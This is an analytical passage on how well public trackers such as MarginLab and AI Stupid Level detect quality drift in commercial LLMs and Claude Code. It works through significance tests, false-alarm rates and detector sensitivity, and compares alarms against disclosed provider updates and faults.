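MarginLab tests the Claude Code product rather than an API, running it once a day on about 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's policy of always using the latest release of Claude Code and the best available model. A shift in the results can therefore come from the tool, the model or the servers, and an announced release can cause one.

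In late January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over 655 runs, compared with a baseline of 58%. A Hacker News discussion, reproduced on frontpage, presented this as a statistically significant drop over the past month. If the baseline is exact and the runs are independent, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{0.58-0.54}{\sqrt{0.58\times0.42/655}}\approx2.07$$

The two-sided p-value is 0.04, which is marginal even for a single test. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, $z$ would fall to about 1.5 and the p-value would rise to 0.14.

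Checking every day weakens the evidence further. With a 5% error rate for each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 separate months is 46%. Also checking the overlapping 30-day periods in between makes a false alarm more likely.

The binomial formula may also give the wrong noise level. If MarginLab repeats the same tasks, differences in their difficulty add no noise and $z$ understates the evidence. Errors shared by runs on the same day have the opposite effect. With 50 runs a day and an intraclass correlation of 0.02, they nearly double the variance and reduce $z$ to about 1.5. Daily pass rates from a stable period would show which effect is larger.

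In the Hacker News discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, criticised the small sample and the single daily run. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, and mentioned overloaded servers as one source of random variation. By the binomial formula, running 300 tasks five times a day would reduce the standard error of a day's score from 7 points to about 1.3, but errors that affect all of a day's runs would remain.

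*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists MarginLab's thresholds as ±13.8 percentage points for 50 runs, ±4.8 for 350 and ±2.3 for 1,400. With a pass rate of 56%, the binomial formula gives 13.8, 5.2 and 2.6, so the thresholds for the two larger samples look slightly too low. After a lasting 4-point fall, a single day's score would drop below the 50-run threshold only about 8% of the time. A CUSUM chart with $k=0.5$ and $h=5$ on the same daily scores would take about a month to detect that fall. If the scores are independent, it would average 938 days between false alarms.

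### Alarms and disclosed dates

The most direct way to check a monitor is to compare its alarms with the dates of changes that providers have disclosed, but public monitors could have detected few of those changes.

| Change | Monitor | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI redirects a Mistral model | B3IT | detected, and explained by a public announcement |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 31 July 2026 | AI Stupid Level | dated to the same day |
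| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 13 August 2026 | AI Stupid Level | dated to 12 August |
| Claude Code, March and April 2026 | MarginLab | too little published data to judge |
| Anthropic API faults, August and September 2025 | logprob survey | no Anthropic endpoints |
| | AI Stupid Level | no clean baseline, unreliable early series |

Of the changes AI Stupid Level recorded, those in DeepSeek's models best match known updates. It recorded V4 Flash's answers doubling in length overnight on 31 July, from 510 to 1,045 tokens, while the cost of each correct answer almost doubled. V4 Pro's answers grew from 728 to 1,478 tokens on 12 August. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, noticed the new Pro version the same day and found no obvious announcement. it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) gives the release date as 13 August and reports that DeepSeek briefly posted a note about improved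 abilities before removing it. Time zones may explain the one-day difference.

However, these matches don't validate the Page-Hinkley detectors, because AI Stupid Level dated the new builds from identifiers that the API returned. The detectors respond only to falls in quality, and the updates may have improved it. In AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026), V4 Flash rose from 80 to 90 points and V4 Pro also moved into the top tier. A user who charted only falls in accuracy would probably have missed both updates, but a chart of answer length would have shown them almost at once.

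AI Stupid Level also reports that the pass rate of GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell from 94% to 87% in March 2026. This decline and the refusal changes that AI Watchman reported can't be used to check the monitors because they have no disclosed date or cause.

For the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, MarginLab was testing the affected product, but its daily results for those weeks would be needed to tell whether it noticed. Its sample sizes show what it could have detected:

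- The lower default reasoning effort lasted 34 days. In that time, MarginLab would have completed about 1,700 runs, enough to detect a fall of 3.4 points 80% of the time if the baseline was exact.
- The bug in idle sessions would not have appeared in runs without an hour's pause. Anthropic adds that an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, and that finding the cause took over a week.
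- The limit on answer length lasted four days, or about 200 runs. The 3% drop that Anthropic measured is smaller than the standard error of 3.5 points.

According to LeadDev, user complaints had been growing for about a month when Anthropic explained these changes. The explanation doesn't cover January, so it isn't evidence for or against the fall from 58% to 54%.

AI Stupid Level's API scores could have served as a control here, but its change points from that spring come from the faulty mixed series.

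In the summer of 2025, AI Stupid Level's first run came three days after the first Anthropic API fault began, so any baseline for Claude Sonnet 4 would have included faulty answers. A detector could still find the worsening on 29 August or the recovery in September if someone reanalysed the original coding scores.

Providers' dates are imperfect too. Anthropic did not list Claude Opus 3 among the models affected by the second fault until 12 September, more than two weeks after that fault began. Anyone who checked an Opus 3 alarm against the incident report before then would have wrongly counted the alarm as false.
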